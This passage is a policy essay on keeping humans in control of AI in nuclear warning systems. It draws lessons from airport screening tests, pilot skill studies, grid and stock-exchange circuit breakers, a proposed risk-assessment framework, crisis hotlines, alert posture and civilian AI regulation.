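People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer checking software that is almost always right has the same problem.

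Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans they see. A military could likewise plant errors in its software's output and count how many its officers catch. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within about ten percentage points. It should run these tests on separate equipment, because in 1979 a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens and caused a false alarm.

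Drills without the software should train judgement as well as procedure. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots' hands-on flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed, and these tasks are closer to a warning officer's work.

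Operators can fall back on manual control only if the equipment still allows it, as it did at Ukraine's substations in 2015. North American grid rules now require some preparation for this, including plans for restarting a dead grid and regular tests of the generators that can start without outside power. Another standard, TOP-010, requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003.

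### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic pauses. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced a price band for each share, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Another rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

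The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices fell further on three of the four days. The price bands for individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. With so many prices missing, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. China abandoned its market-wide breaker in January 2016 after four days of trading, because it seemed to encourage investors to sell before a halt.

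A pause therefore helps most when it stops everyone at once and nobody gains by acting just before it. No institution can stop two nuclear powers at once, as an exchange can halt trading. A government that paused alone might fear that its rival would keep going, and a deadline after which its weapons might be useless would encourage it to fire first. Automatic pauses are easier to use inside one organisation. For example, a power company could require its AI agents to stop and ask a person after disconnecting a certain amount of load.

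### A proposed risk framework for nuclear AI

A policy memo from the think tank that held the February roundtable, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, proposes testing AI before the United States adds more of it to nuclear systems. Strategic Command would write the framework with DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. It would cover:

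- false statements: how often a model invents information, measured under realistic conditions and on data like those it would meet in use, some of which may be secret
- human oversight: how operators behave with the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- security: what the system and its operators do when testers attack it, for instance with poisoned data

Testing tired operators is the best part of the memo, because the Pentagon could measure both how often the model makes errors and what share of them people catch. The memo would also vary the checks by use, with lighter ones for a model that predicts how a warhead ages than for one that advises on an attack.

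The memo does not specify what error rate would keep a system out of service. Strategic Command would help write and run the tests, although it also wants the tools. The Pentagon's AI office would also help run the tests, and the memo would give that office and DARPA seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal. All of these bodies belong to the government that is buying the software. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable also found that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, while developers know little about nuclear operations.

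A Senate committee's text for the 2027 defence bill would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a record of failures and near misses with military AI. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check independently that systems work in realistic conditions. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

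### Buying time with diplomacy

An agreement with a rival can prevent an alarm or remove the need to answer it quickly, whereas better software saves minutes at most. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried text, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. When Israel attacked the USS Liberty during the 1967 Middle East war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship.

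A hotline helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Participants at the February roundtable mentioned building on CATALINK, a proposed crisis link for leaders, as one of the less risky uses of AI in nuclear command. CATALINK would still need leaders willing to reply and, now that deepfakes have spread, a reliable way to confirm who was writing.

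Launch notifications can prevent false alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch area and the planned area of impact. Software could deliver such notices directly to radar operators' screens to avoid a repeat of the 1995 alarm over a Norwegian rocket. Operators would still have to watch the missile, since an attacker could send a false notice.

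Changing alert posture could save the most time. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, so crews no longer waited beside armed aircraft. A country can also give up launch on warning, which removes the deadline for deciding whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues' model supports lower alert levels but does not establish how they would affect deliberate war. In a crisis, both sides might hurry to put their weapons back on alert, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack. Lowering alert levels is safest for countries with submarines or other forces that would survive an attack.

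### Rules for hospitals, power grids and AI companies

Some civilian rules are more specific than the nuclear pledges. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, or if it triages emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that their human overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The act exempts military systems, so its oversight rules would not apply to AI used in France's nuclear command.

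In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that software for urgent decisions would not qualify, because doctors would lack the time for that review. Whether people have time to review a recommendation is a sensible test of human oversight, and it would count against many uses of AI under launch on warning.

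On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Disclosure could help most with infrastructure, because a company cannot tell from its own records alone that others share a dangerous fault. The compact's effect will depend largely on whether governments agree to commitments that outsiders can check.

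### Verification, secrecy and military disadvantage

Sceptics of an international agreement object that nobody could verify it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer reads the sensor data or just approves a score, and engineers can change software within minutes of an inspection. According to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto notes that governments now have to track how complex systems behave as well as what other nations intend. The objection is strong against a treaty that limits software. It is weaker against launch notifications, which the other side can check against its own sensors, and it hardly applies to testing one's own systems, since a country that removes its own false alarms is safer whatever its rival does.

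Governments have reason to keep a warning system's weaknesses secret, because an enemy could exploit them. Testers with security clearance can work without publishing error rates, but the public then has to trust the testers. The UN resolution allows for this secrecy by requesting information from states only "without prejudice to national security". In 1980, during the Cold War, Hart and Goldwater published the number of warning conferences and the causes of several false alarms, which is a precedent for telling the public more. A government could report incidents involving AI in the same way and leave out technical details.

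The military objection to careful procedures is that they lose to fast ones. This may be true in a conventional air war, where a side that stops to check every target may lose weapons or chances to strike that its rival keeps. Speed matters less in nuclear retaliation for a country whose submarines can survive an attack, because it does not have to fire first to deter one. A smaller nuclear power has more reason to hurry if it fears losing its whole arsenal. Its rivals could reduce that fear by not threatening its missiles, which may do more to protect its leaders' judgement than any rule about software. Many of the design measures also add very little delay. Showing satellite and radar readings separately takes no longer than showing a combined score, and most of the testing and drills can be done years before a crisis.
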